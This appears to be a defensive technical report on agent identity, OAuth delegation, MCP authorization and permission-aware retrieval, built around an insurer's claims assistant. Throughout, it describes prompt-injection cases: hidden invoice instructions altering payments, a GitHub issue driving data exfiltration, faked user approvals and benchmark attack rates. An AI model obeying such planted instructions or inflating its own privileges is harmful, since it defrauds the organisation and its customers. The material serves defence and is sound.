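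They are firmer about static API keys, which they call an "antipattern" for agent identity. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, it does not identify the agent that is calling, and it usually lasts for months. Replacing it means finding every program that relies on it. Developers like API keys because they take minutes to set up. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March that current practice in AI frequently violates basic security principles.

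The insurer may have an old policy system that cannot read the assistant's credential. The draft allows the assistant to exchange its main credential for a secondary one that the older system accepts. If the system accepts only a permanent key, the insurer can at least keep that key in a separate component and give the assistant access to the component instead.

### Checking the agent before issuing a credential

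If the assistant used a password to obtain its first credential, the insurer would have to store that password somewhere, and an intruder could steal it. SPIFFE systems avoid this by collecting evidence from the platform the assistant runs on. When the assistant starts, the identity service might check which machine it is on and which software package it came from, then compare both with the assistant's registration.

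Kasselman and colleagues call this a posture assessment. It can also cover the software's hash, origin and settings, and evidence from security hardware. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, how long that credential lasts and which identifier the agent gets. In the earlier test server example, such a check could have given the forgotten test copy a different identity from the live assistant's, but a developer could still have granted that identity too much access.

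*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tying an agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model, and checking both whenever the agent performs a critical operation. The insurer could do this for the claims assistant's code but not for its hosted language model, because the insurer has no copy of the model to check.

Neither kind of check covers the text an agent has read. An agent that has read an invoice containing malicious instructions still passes, because it is running approved code on an approved machine.

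The assistant renews its credential automatically before it expires, and the identity service can repeat the posture check each time. SPIFFE also supplies a new private key with each credential. If the insurer learns of a serious flaw in the assistant's software, it can change the policy so that the flawed version fails the check. The assistant then loses its credential at the next renewal, and nobody has to find copies of it. The drawback is that all 40 agents stop working if the identity service fails for longer than a credential lasts.

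### When a proxy ends the connection

The assistant can prove its identity to the payments service when it connects. TLS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The payments service can then attribute everything it receives over that connection to the assistant.

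This fails when a proxy, such as a gateway or load balancer, decrypts incoming traffic and opens a second connection to the payments service, as proxies often do. The payments service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the assistant's, so if all 40 agents use the same gateway, it can't tell them apart. The gateway could add a label naming the agent, but then an intruder who controlled the gateway could impersonate any of them.

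For these cases, Kasselman and colleagues recommend authenticating each request separately. The assistant can attach a WIMSE proof token, a short signed statement that gives the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the assistant's credential. Or it can sign parts of the request itself, including a digest of the content. If an intruder at the gateway changed the plumber's $1,800 to $18,000, the digest would no longer match. A gateway that edits requests for legitimate reasons, such as removing personal details, would also break the signature, so the insurer has to decide which parts the gateway may change.

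An intruder could also copy a signed request and send it again, because nothing ties the request to a particular connection. To avoid paying the plumber twice, the payments service has to reject any request that has expired, was meant for another service or carries a unique number it has already received.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

If the insurer replaces its API keys every 90 days, a stolen key could work for up to 90 days, compared with 15 minutes for a short-lived token. If theft is equally likely at any moment, the thief can use the key for 45 days on average, but the token for only seven and a half minutes. This difference matters most when a credential sits in a log file or an old backup before anyone finds it. A key from a month-old backup may well still work, but a 15-minute token would have expired.

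At one request a second, a thief could still make 900 calls before a 15-minute token expired. If the test server's diagnostics page displayed the current token instead of a permanent key, a stranger could get a new token by reloading the page every 15 minutes. Tying each token to a private key would prevent the stranger from using it, unless the page also displayed that key.

Short-lived credentials do even less to stop an intruder who controls the assistant's machine. Security hardware can prevent the intruder from copying the private key, but the intruder may still be able to sign requests with it from that machine. Short lifetimes also don't help against prompt injection, because a misdirected assistant needs its own valid token for only a second or two to request the payment.

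Guidance on protecting tokens is further along than guidance on agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. Booth and colleagues had already listed NIST's work on token theft among the guidelines they would apply to agents.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to credentials. This rule is easy to follow in the claims assistant, because the code around the model can add the token to each outgoing request. It is much harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs code. Suppose one of the insurer's agents fixes bugs and can run commands on its own machine. If its token is in a file there, the model can request a command that prints the file, and the agent will add the output to the model's context. To prevent this, the insurer can keep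 the token in a separate program that the agent's commands cannot read, and have that program add the token to permitted requests.

Tokens can also reach the model by accident. A failed tool call may return an error message that quotes the whole request, including the token, and many agents pass error messages straight to the model so it can try again. The insurer should strip credentials from tool results before the model receives them.

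### Owners, shared accounts and sub-agents

Each agent also needs a human owner who can explain its purpose and decide when to retire it. Companies already manage staff accounts with the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across services. When a handler joins the insurer, its central directory can use SCIM to create the accounts she needs and switch them off when she leaves.

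*AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for agents. It contains a readable name, a unique username, a setting that marks the agent as active or inactive, and a list of owners, who may be people, groups or other agents. An agent can also join a group and receive that group's access, as an employee would. The proposal is an individual draft, also a work in progress, and expires on 7 December 2026.

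The owners field is optional, and the draft's sample record, which describes an agent for tour guides, lists no owner. The insurer should make the field compulsory. It should probably also record a team alongside the responsible person, since an agent can easily stay in use after its owner leaves the job.

Shared accounts undermine all of this. If seven of the insurer's agents use one account at the payments service, the service's log shows which account requested a wrong payment but not which agent, and switching off the account stops all seven. Carleton, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says such sharing happens because the person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials at the services it will use, so in practice nobody issues one for each agent.

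Carleton's draft would remove that step. An administrator configures the payments service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a short-lived statement for each agent, and the payments service accepts agents that have never connected to it before, setting their permissions based on properties such as group or role. This makes it easy to give each agent its own identity, but it also concentrates risk in the platform's signing key, because an intruder who obtained it could invent agents with any role. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, not the delegation that the claims assistant needs to act for a handler.

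Identities that are easy to create are especially useful for sub-agents. The claims assistant might start a helper for 90 seconds to read a surveyor's 200-page report, and creating an account for the helper in every service could take longer than the job. The insurer could register only the assistant through SCIM and have the platform give the helper a short-lived identity that can read only that report. If the helper used the assistant's identity instead, a malicious instruction in the report might trigger a payment.

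An agent that can create other agents could use them to increase its own power. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) is an individual draft that builds on the proposal by Wahl and colleagues. It recommends that a new agent not have broader authority than the agent responsible for it unless local policy explicitly permits this and someone audits the decision. Without such a rule, the claims assistant could create a helper with a higher payment limit and direct it to make payments that exceed the assistant's own limit.

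### Suspending and retiring an agent

When the insurer replaces the claims assistant, it needs to end the old version's access everywhere. Wahl and colleagues' design lets the insurer mark an agent as inactive, but the effect depends on each service that receives the update. One service might cancel the agent's tokens, while another might block new logins but leave existing tokens working.

Kushwaha, who works at Oracle, proposes five states with more precise effects.

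| State | When the insurer would use it | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Established | It has registered the assistant but not finished its checks | The assistant cannot authenticate |
| Active | The assistant is in normal use | Its ordinary permissions apply |
| Suspended | The claims team wants a temporary pause | Services should revoke or suspend its tokens |
| Quarantined | The security team suspects an attack | Services must block all access, revoke tokens and preserve the record unchanged |
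| Archived | The insurer has retired the assistant for good | Services must revoke its tokens; they should keep the record for audit |

An archived agent cannot return to service, so if the insurer wants the assistant back, it has to register a new one. This rule prevents anyone from quietly restoring authority that the insurer has withdrawn and keeps the old log entries tied to one agent. Kushwaha also includes an optional end date, which would suit a three-month pilot that its owner might otherwise forget to switch off.

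A SCIM record may take a while to reach every service, so urgent cases need a faster revocation signal. The insurer can instead stop issuing credentials to the agent. In Carleton's sample, the platform's signed statement lasts five minutes, so if the access token lasts 15 minutes, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 20. With that approach, the service receives no signal that the agent has been permanently retired, and someone still has to take over any documents the agent owned.

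Neither method necessarily cancels permanent API keys created outside the identity system. Before archiving the assistant, its owner should therefore check the inventory for older services that gave it a key, and cancel those keys.

### Are agents workloads or insiders?

People who work on agent identity disagree about how new the problem is. At a June 2026 meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman argued that AI is software, that agents are workloads, and that people tend to invent new protocols for AI when suitable ones already exist. This is a strong practical argument, because engineers have spent years finding and fixing flaws in standards such as OAuth, and a protocol designed from scratch would probably repeat some of them. The people who wrote the draft are not neutral, since several work for companies that sell identity products, and Kasselman is also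 a chair of the working group.

Others at the meeting wanted the work to go ahead but had doubts about the draft. Yaron Sheffer said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked whether the WIMSE parts could work without OAuth. Justin Richer, also a chair, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload.

Richer's question is a good one. A nightly payroll job does much the same thing every night, so knowing which code is running helps a lot in predicting what it will do. Knowing the claims assistant's identity helps much less, because the assistant can behave unexpectedly even when its identity is genuine.

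Some security industry criticism is less opposed to the IETF draft than it first appears. The Coalition for Secure AI objects to identity systems built around long-lived human accounts, because agents may be short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. It proposes a short-lived identity tied to the agent's code, which is close to AIMS. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Artis warns against "forcing agents into an identity model built for a fundamentally different kind of workload". He promotes his own credential design, which he describes as aligned with WIMSE. The identity vendor Aembit considers AIMS a useful concept but stresses that an early draft is not a standard.

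Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is more concerned with what happens after an agent has logged in. He argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The insurer already treats its staff this way. A valid login does not prove that a handler is honest or careful, so the insurer limits how much she can pay and has a colleague review large claims.

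The comparison with employees has limits. A handler might find a changed bank account odd and phone the plumber. The assistant might miss the change, and 50 copies with the same weakness might be running at three in the morning. Logins designed for people also work poorly for agents, which have no phone to approve a login prompt.

The IETF approach is better for issuing credentials, because short-lived keys and automatic renewal suit software far better than passwords do. Nadella's comparison is more useful for supervision, and the insurer can adopt it while keeping workload credentials. The main disagreement is over how much to trust an agent that passes a posture check. Approved code is good evidence that a payroll job will behave as intended, but much weaker evidence that an agent reading strangers' invoices will.

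NIST leans towards reusing existing standards while giving agents their own identities. A NIST blog post recommends treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It says existing ways of delegating access can serve many uses of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, SCIM and OAuth among the standards they are considering, but they leave open what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should change with each task, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware or software. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to link its identity to the person who approves its actions. Their initial project would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted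 sources.

The project has moved slowly. In November 2026, its page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper wrote "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it was still gathering input for a draft project description. NIST has also started a blog series on agent identity, and the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues promised, with worked examples using commercial products, is therefore probably some way off. In the meantime, the insurer can start with SPIFFE, since companies already use it widely for other software.

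## Deciding what an agent may do and on whose behalf

A valid credential proves to the payments service that the claims assistant is calling, but the service still has to decide whether to make the payment, which depends partly on who is asking for it. When a handler asks the assistant to pay a plumber, the assistant acts for her. Another of the insurer's agents checks for duplicate invoices overnight with no user involved, so it acts on its own authority. OAuth has a separate procedure for each case.

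### Two ways to obtain a token

Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorization code grant for an agent that acts for a user. The assistant sends the handler's browser to the authorization server, which issues access tokens. She logs in there, ideally with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, and approves the access the assistant requests. The server then sends her browser back to the assistant with a short code. The assistant contacts the server directly, authenticates with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token. The handler's password never passes through the assistant, and a thief who copied the code would also need the assistant's credential to use it.

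The duplicate checker uses the client credentials grant, which lets it authenticate and receive a token without anyone logging in. An administrator still had to decide in advance what the agent could request.

Using the second procedure for the claims assistant would be a mistake, even though it has fewer steps, because the payments service could not then apply each handler's personal limit.

### What the access token contains

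An access token for the claims assistant might hold these fields.

| Field | Value | What it tells the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The insurer's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| Client (`client_id`) | The claims assistant | Which agent is calling |
| Subject (`sub`) | The handler's staff number | Which user the agent is acting for |
| Audience (`aud`) | The payments service | Which service should accept the token |
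| Scope (`scope`) | `payments.request` | What kind of action the token allows |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 on 7 December 2026 | When to stop accepting it |

The authorization server signs the token, so the assistant cannot replace the handler's number with her manager's. The payments service checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time, then uses both the agent's and the user's identity to decide whether to allow the request. If the token is a random string with no readable fields, the service requests the same information from the authorization server.

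The scope is the weakest field here because `payments.request` covers both a $50 payment and a $50,000 one. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token carry structured details, such as the amount, the payee and the claim number. Without it, the payments service has to get those limits from somewhere else.

### Where three sets of limits overlap

An agent's effective permission is the set of actions that the user, the agent and the task all allow. For the burst pipe claim, the limits might look like this.

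| | Handler | Assistant | This task | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $5,000 | Up to $2,500 | Up to $1,800 | Up to $1,800 |
| Payee | Any supplier | Verified suppliers | The plumber on the claim | That plumber's verified account |
| Claims | All claims in her region | All household claims | The burst pipe claim | The burst pipe claim |

The assistant requests $1,800 for the plumber's verified account. The request is within all three sets of limits, so the payments service pays. If a hidden line in the invoice causes the model to request $2,400 instead, the payments service refuses because the amount exceeds the limit for this task. It refuses even though the handler could authorize that amount herself and the assistant could request it on another claim.

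The payments service has to make this comparison itself, because an intruder who controlled the assistant could skip a check made in the assistant's own code.

A bad payment that fits the limits will pass even a perfect comparison. If the plumber billed $1,800 for only $900 of work, the request passes. Alhindi (2026) acknowledges the same gap in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, in a system with much stricter enforcement, where an agent permitted to approve invoices can still approve a false one.

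The task limit is also the hardest of the three to set, because the insurer needs a new one for each request, while the handler's and the assistant's limits can stay the same for months. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission", but their draft doesn't cover how to turn it into permissions. The insurer has an easier job than most, because its claims system already records an approved repair estimate and a supplier for each claim. As long as the assistant can't edit those records, the payments service can take the limits from them without relying on a model to interpret the handler's request.

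Testing can help show which tools an agent needs. *Aletheia* (2026) studies the permissions requested in written rules for coding agents. It removes one permission, has the agent do a software task, and checks whether the result still passes the task's tests. The insurer could remove a permission from a test copy of the assistant and rerun 100 old claims. If the assistant still handles all 100 correctly, the permission is probably unnecessary, although the sample might not include a rare type of claim that needs it.

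### How far a broad grant can reach

The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025 shows what can happen when many companies give one application broad access. Drift is an AI chat product for visitors to company websites. Its customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records, and each connection gave Drift an OAuth token. Attackers stole these tokens and used them from about 8 to 18 August to export data from Drift's customers. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that confirmed losses.

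Customers had already approved the access that the tokens gave, so the attackers didn't need any customer's password, and a second login step would not have stopped them. They copied support cases and account records, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

There is no sign that anyone manipulated Drift's AI. The attack would also have worked on an ordinary calendar application with the same access. But agents make such access more common, because an agent is more useful when it can reach more systems. A chat tool that records sales leads probably doesn't need to export years of support cases. Narrower scopes would have reduced each customer's loss, and tokens tied to a private key would have been harder to use from the attackers' own machines.

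Broad access is dangerous even when nobody steals the token. Alhindi describes an attack on an agent that was reading public issue reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One report contained instructions to copy data from private repositories into a public one. The agent followed them, and it was able to copy the data because its token covered every repository its user could reach.

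### Passing authority to the next service

The payments service may consist of several programs, such as one that checks for fraud, one that updates the accounts and one that contacts the bank. The simplest design passes the assistant's access token from one to the next. Kasselman and colleagues warn against this. If any of these programs writes the token to a log, a thief who finds it can start a new payment with a different amount.

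One recommendation is to pass transaction tokens, rather than access tokens, between the programs inside a service. When a request to pay $1,800 arrives, for example, the payments service exchanges the access token for a transaction token that contains the amount, details of the caller and a unique transaction number. The transaction token expires quickly, and someone who copied it could not use it to start another payment or to change $1,800 to $18,000.

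A tool that needs to call a separate service uses a different process, called token exchange. Suppose the payments service has to add an entry to the insurer's accounting system. It sends the assistant's token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the accounting system. The server can issue a token that still identifies the handler but only permits new entries. If the accounting system belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the payments service first obtains a signed grant, then presents it to that company's server. The IETF specification for this, identity chaining, was in its final round of public comments in May 2026, according to an IETF announcement.

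Forwarding the original token would be easier, but the accounting system would then have to accept a token whose audience is the payments service. Once it stops checking the audience, it will also accept tokens stolen from any other service that uses the same authorization server. It could also use the forwarded token to request payments, which it has no reason to do. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification bans forwarding. It requires a server to check that each token was meant for it and not to accept or pass on any other.

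### What remains unsettled when agents call other agents

Suppose the claims assistant calls a fraud-checking agent, which then calls an outside company's agent to examine a photograph. The request that reaches the outside agent should identify the handler who started it and the two agents it passed through. Current standards can convey the handler's identity fairly well, but they are poor at conveying the chain of agents.

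*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft, allows an application to submit a second token that identifies an "actor", meaning whoever is acting for the user. It leaves future extensions to define how a server should check that token and whether the resulting grant should mention the actor. Under the draft, those extensions must address the risk that an application might combine a real user's token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates what the agent may do.

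The same draft forbids an application from reusing a grant at a second company's authorization server. Each further step needs a new grant or "other mechanisms". The rule is sensible, but it means the insurer has to arrange trust separately with every company in the chain.

Tokens also don't control the text that agents send each other. Alhindi built a demonstration team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent can read supplier emails but cannot pay anyone. A second can approve payments and a third can make them, so no agent can complete a payment alone. Yet the email agent may repeat a hidden instruction to the invoice agent, which may repeat it to the coordinator, and each message is permitted.

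Meta's Rule of Two is a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can reach private data, and it can change things or send information out. A team of agents can have all three properties even if each agent follows the rule. Alhindi's system lists every permission and message route before the team starts, and an analysis of that list found unsafe combinations that checks on individual agents missed. The method requires a fixed team, so it would suit an accounts office with five known agents but not an assistant that creates temporary helpers as it works.

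### Replacing 6,000 consents with 12 approvals

In MCP's standard design, each employee authorizes each server separately, so a company with 500 staff and 12 servers needs 6,000 consents (AI Beat, 2026). The security team may have no record of them, and when an employee leaves, someone has to cancel up to 12 one at a time.

The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code were among the first applications.

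Underneath is the grant from the draft by Parecki and colleagues. Suppose an outside repair company runs an MCP server through which the claims assistant can book plumbers. The process has five steps:

1. The handler logs in to the assistant through the insurer's identity provider, and the assistant receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement to the identity provider and requests access to the repair company's server.
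3. The identity provider checks the insurer's policy, which may depend on the handler's group or role. If the policy allows it, the provider issues a signed grant that names the handler, the assistant and the repair company's authorization server.
4. The assistant presents the grant to that authorization server, which checks the signature, confirms that it is the intended recipient and confirms that the assistant is the application named in the grant.
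5. The repair company's server applies its own rules, which may narrow the access, and issues an access token.

The handler never sees a consent screen for the repair company. The draft limits this process to services outside the insurer's own domain, so the insurer would use ordinary OAuth for its internal payments service.

With 12 servers, administrators now make 12 approvals instead of staff making 6,000. They also have to choose which groups can use each server and with what scopes, so distinguishing three groups would mean 36 decisions, which people can still review properly. However, a careless approval by an administrator could expose the data of all 500 employees, whereas a careless employee exposes only her own.

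Central approval also leaves open most of what an agent may actually do. It might let handlers book repairs through the assistant without settling whether the assistant should book a $4,000 emergency crew for a dripping tap, or whether the request came from the handler or from a line in a customer's email. The repair company's server and the insurer's own checks still have to catch unjustified bookings and requests that didn't come from the handler.

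When a company revokes an employee's access at the identity provider, access tokens that the repair company has already issued may keep working until they expire. In the examples by Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. The claim in the extension's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that revocation takes effect immediately is therefore probably too optimistic. An insurer that wants quick revocation should ask each supplier how long its tokens last.

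The extension is stable, but the grant beneath it is still an IETF working draft and could change.

### What changed in MCP in July 2026

MCP's latest revision came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as one of the protocol's most significant releases, mainly because servers no longer have to keep session state between requests. The changes to authorization are smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation says they introduce no fundamentally new concepts, and the identity vendor Descope considers authorization mostly unchanged.

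The full list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project includes three that affect the insurer:

- If an authorization server identifies itself in its response, the application must check that it is the server the application meant to use. This makes it harder for a hostile server to trick the assistant into sending it a code from an honest one.
- An application must store its credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials at another.
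- The older method by which applications register themselves with a server is now deprecated. Its replacement identifies an application by a web address where the application publishes its details.

Authorization is still optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the new revision and accept requests from anyone.

The revision's handling of scopes can let an assistant's permissions build up. If the assistant's token doesn't cover an action, the server can reply with the scopes the action requires, and the assistant can then request a broader token. This is better than asking for everything at the start, but under the specification, applications should request the new scopes together with all the earlier ones so that they don't lose access. An assistant that reads files in the morning and deletes one at noon could still have permission to delete files in the afternoon. The insurer can limit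 this build-up by starting each claim with a fresh, narrow token.

### Why clicking "approve" is not authorization

Many agents pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to confirm it. The claims assistant might display "Pay $1,800 to the plumber?" with an "approve" button. When the handler clicks it, her answer goes to the assistant's own code, so the payments service has no evidence that she clicked anything. A compromised assistant could report an approval that never happened, or display $1,800 and request $18,000.

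Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient. The authorization server has to turn the user's confirmation into a grant that other services can verify. One protocol for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The assistant asks the authorization server for permission to make the payment, and the server notifies the handler on her phone. She approves the payment there, outside the assistant's control, and the server issues a token.

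This works well only if the notification and the token contain the same details. If the phone shows $1,800 and the plumber's name, and the token permits exactly that payment, a dishonest assistant gains nothing by requesting more afterwards. But the handler can't see what she is approving if the phone shows only "Claims assistant requests payment access". Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA isn't well suited to cases where an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs confirmation, and that this may require further standards work.

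Frequent requests make approval less useful. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) point out in *ToolFence* that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the scrutiny the prompts are supposed to provide. If a handler receives 60 requests a day and one in 3,000 is malicious, she will see a malicious request about once every 50 working days, after approving almost 3,000 legitimate ones.

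The insurer could let the payments service process routine cases automatically and ask the handler only about unusual ones, such as a supplier's new bank account or an amount above the repair estimate. If she received three such requests a day, she would have time to phone the plumber.

### What happens when researchers attack the permissions

Researchers have tested whether tool permissions limit prompt injection by giving agents ordinary tasks and planting hostile instructions in the material the agents read. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these tests, provides working tools, user tasks and attacker goals, so researchers can measure both how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. They need both measures because an agent that refuses every request would block every attack but complete no tasks.

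Two systems from 2025, Progent and CaMeL, are the usual starting points. Progent checks an agent's tool calls against policies. CaMeL restricts how information moves. One model plans the work from the user's trusted request, while a second model that cannot act reads the untrusted documents. A special program tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. This separation is attractive but slow. When Li and colleagues measured running time on a subset of tasks, CaMeL's overhead was 12.95×, compared with 1.63× for their own system, ToolFence.

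ToolFence first uses a model that receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. This model lists the permitted tools, the allowed source for each input, and limits on how often the agent can act. A program with fixed rules then checks every tool call. If the agent needs a permission missing from the list, a separate model reviews the case and can add a narrow permission. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. The agent's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell by 2.0 percentage points.

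ToolFence's most useful feature for the insurer is that it checks the inputs as well as the tool. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. A hostile message from another source tells the agent to pay a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so a list of permitted tools would allow the payment. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill.

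But that check would probably not protect the claims assistant from a false account number in the plumber's own invoice, because the handler told the assistant to use that document. The insurer still needs to compare the account number with its list of verified suppliers, which no one can change by sending an invoice.

Alhindi enforced permissions in seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of its main security properties. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks any call the agent has no permission to make. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. In a harsher test, the attacker controlled the agent's code as well as the text it read, and the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks. The other attacks presumably used permissions that the agent needed for its job.

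The starting rates of 48% and 21.2% don't show which system faced the harder test, because the two teams used different setups. Alhindi's demonstration team also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a company with a current model might see quite different numbers.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer, though. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two settings and found that the more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complex instructions. Having the agent write a plan before acting reduced successful attacks for three of the four models, by 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but success rates remained high. Four models are too few to establish a general trend, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Still, the result is a good reason not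 to relax an agent's permissions just because its provider has released an upgrade.

Benchmarks also tend to understate what a determined attacker can do. In AgentLAB, another of the tests that Li and colleagues used, the attack texts are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. If Alhindi's 7% applied to the insurer, someone who sent 100 hostile invoices could expect about seven to work. That would be costly but limited, because each payment would be $1,800 and go to a supplier the insurer has already verified. If the token allowed any amount to any account, a single successful invoice could send a much larger sum to the attacker.

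## Making retrieval respect document permissions

The vector index behind the assistant's document search doesn't enforce permissions unless the insurer adds them. Suppose a fraud investigator saves a note about the customer with the burst pipe in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system. The note's access control list (ACL) lets only the fraud team and the head of claims read it. SharePoint applies that list whenever someone opens the file, but the assistant searches a copy of the text that SharePoint doesn't control.

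### How the note reaches the index

An indexing program logs in to SharePoint with its own broad read access, downloads the note, and splits the text into 30 passages for the index.

The program also has to work out who may read the note. A SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from a library and a site, though any level can set its own. Microsoft's guide to indexing SharePoint for its Azure AI Search service describes a preview feature that collects the users and groups at each level and computes a single list for each file. The program then has to copy that list onto all 30 passages, because the search returns passages rather than whole files. In a system the insurer built itself, a passage that lost its list might be open to everyone, so the system should block access to any passage without one.

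ACLs usually name groups, such as "fraud team". Azure AI Search stores the group's identifier rather than its members' names, which would have to be updated in every passage whenever someone joined or left. When someone searches, it takes their identity from their access token and looks up their current groups, according to Microsoft's documentation on queries. An investigator who leaves the fraud team therefore loses access to its notes without any change to the index.

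Amazon's cloud business, AWS, handles groups differently in its Bedrock knowledge bases. The service copies group memberships when it copies the documents, according to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, so the memberships are only as current as the last copy. It also identifies people by email address. If an investigator leaves and the insurer gives her old address to a new employee, that employee may be able to search her fraud notes. The design in Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses stable identifiers from the company directory instead.

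When the handler asks about water damage, the assistant sends her identity with the query. The search covers only passages whose access list includes her or one of her groups, so it leaves out the fraud note and gives the model the policy terms. An investigator who asked the same question might get both.

These permission checks work only if the assistant sends the right identity. AWS warns that its filter is "not a security boundary", because it accepts whatever email address the application supplies. The insurer should take the address from the handler's login and never let the model fill it in. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the assistant search with the head of claims' permissions.

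### Filtering before or after the search

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of an insurer's claims officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. It compares three ways to enforce this. A company can keep a separate collection for each group of readers, which gives the strongest isolation but duplicates documents and becomes hard to manage as the number of groups grows. It can store permissions with each passage and filter on them during the search. Or it can search everything and discard forbidden passages afterwards, which is the easiest method to build but the weakest, because a single faulty filter can expose those passages to the model. The book's own example filters during the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps separate collections for the most restricted material. This approach would suit the insurer, which could keep medical reports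 in a separate collection.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of protections for RAG and also favours early checks. It cites one study in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. In another, the database applied the permissions itself, and leaks between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The 86.1% may sound worse than it is, because a working filter can still remove the text before the model receives it. But any component that runs before the filter, such as one that reorders the results, handles text the user isn't allowed to read and could log it.

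Filtering passages after retrieval also makes answers less complete. If eight of the ten closest passages come from fraud notes the handler can't read, the model receives only the other two. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization service, advises developers who filter after retrieval to fetch two to three times as many passages as they need.

### Why telling the model to withhold text is not access control

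Giving the model every relevant passage and instructing it not to reveal fraud notes to anyone outside the fraud team would be simpler but less secure. The instruction is only more text in the model's context, and the handler can try to get around it by arguing with the model or asking for a summary, a translation or a yes-or-no answer. Even a model that follows the instruction may give something away, for example by advising her to delay an ordinary payment without saying why.

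Removing forbidden text from the answer doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that deleted short runs of text copied from protected documents. It reduced long verbatim copying to zero, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still revealed hidden facts in other words. An attacker who could ask three questions and adapt to the replies recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

Access control has to keep documents the user isn't allowed to see out of the model's context altogether. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that the access decision should be made outside the model and should be deterministic, meaning that the same user and document always give the same result. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate of this kind that uses only the user's identity and relationship to the document. The wording of a request can't affect the decision because the gate doesn't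 take the text as input.

### When a model makes the access decision

Some researchers have nevertheless tried using a language model to control access. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a plain description of each role and uses it to judge whether a question suits the user's role. The model also checks the answer before the user receives it. This lets a company change a role by editing its description, without relabelling documents or training a classifier.

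The ARBITER test used 603 descriptions of spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each labelled with the types of character that may use it. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. With the best of four models, ARBITER reached 85% accuracy. It blocked 91% of the forbidden questions, and 87% of the questions it blocked were forbidden, which gives a combined F1 score of 89%. Those rates imply that ARBITER let through about 24 forbidden questions and wrongly refused about 35 of the 128 permitted ones, or more than a quarter.

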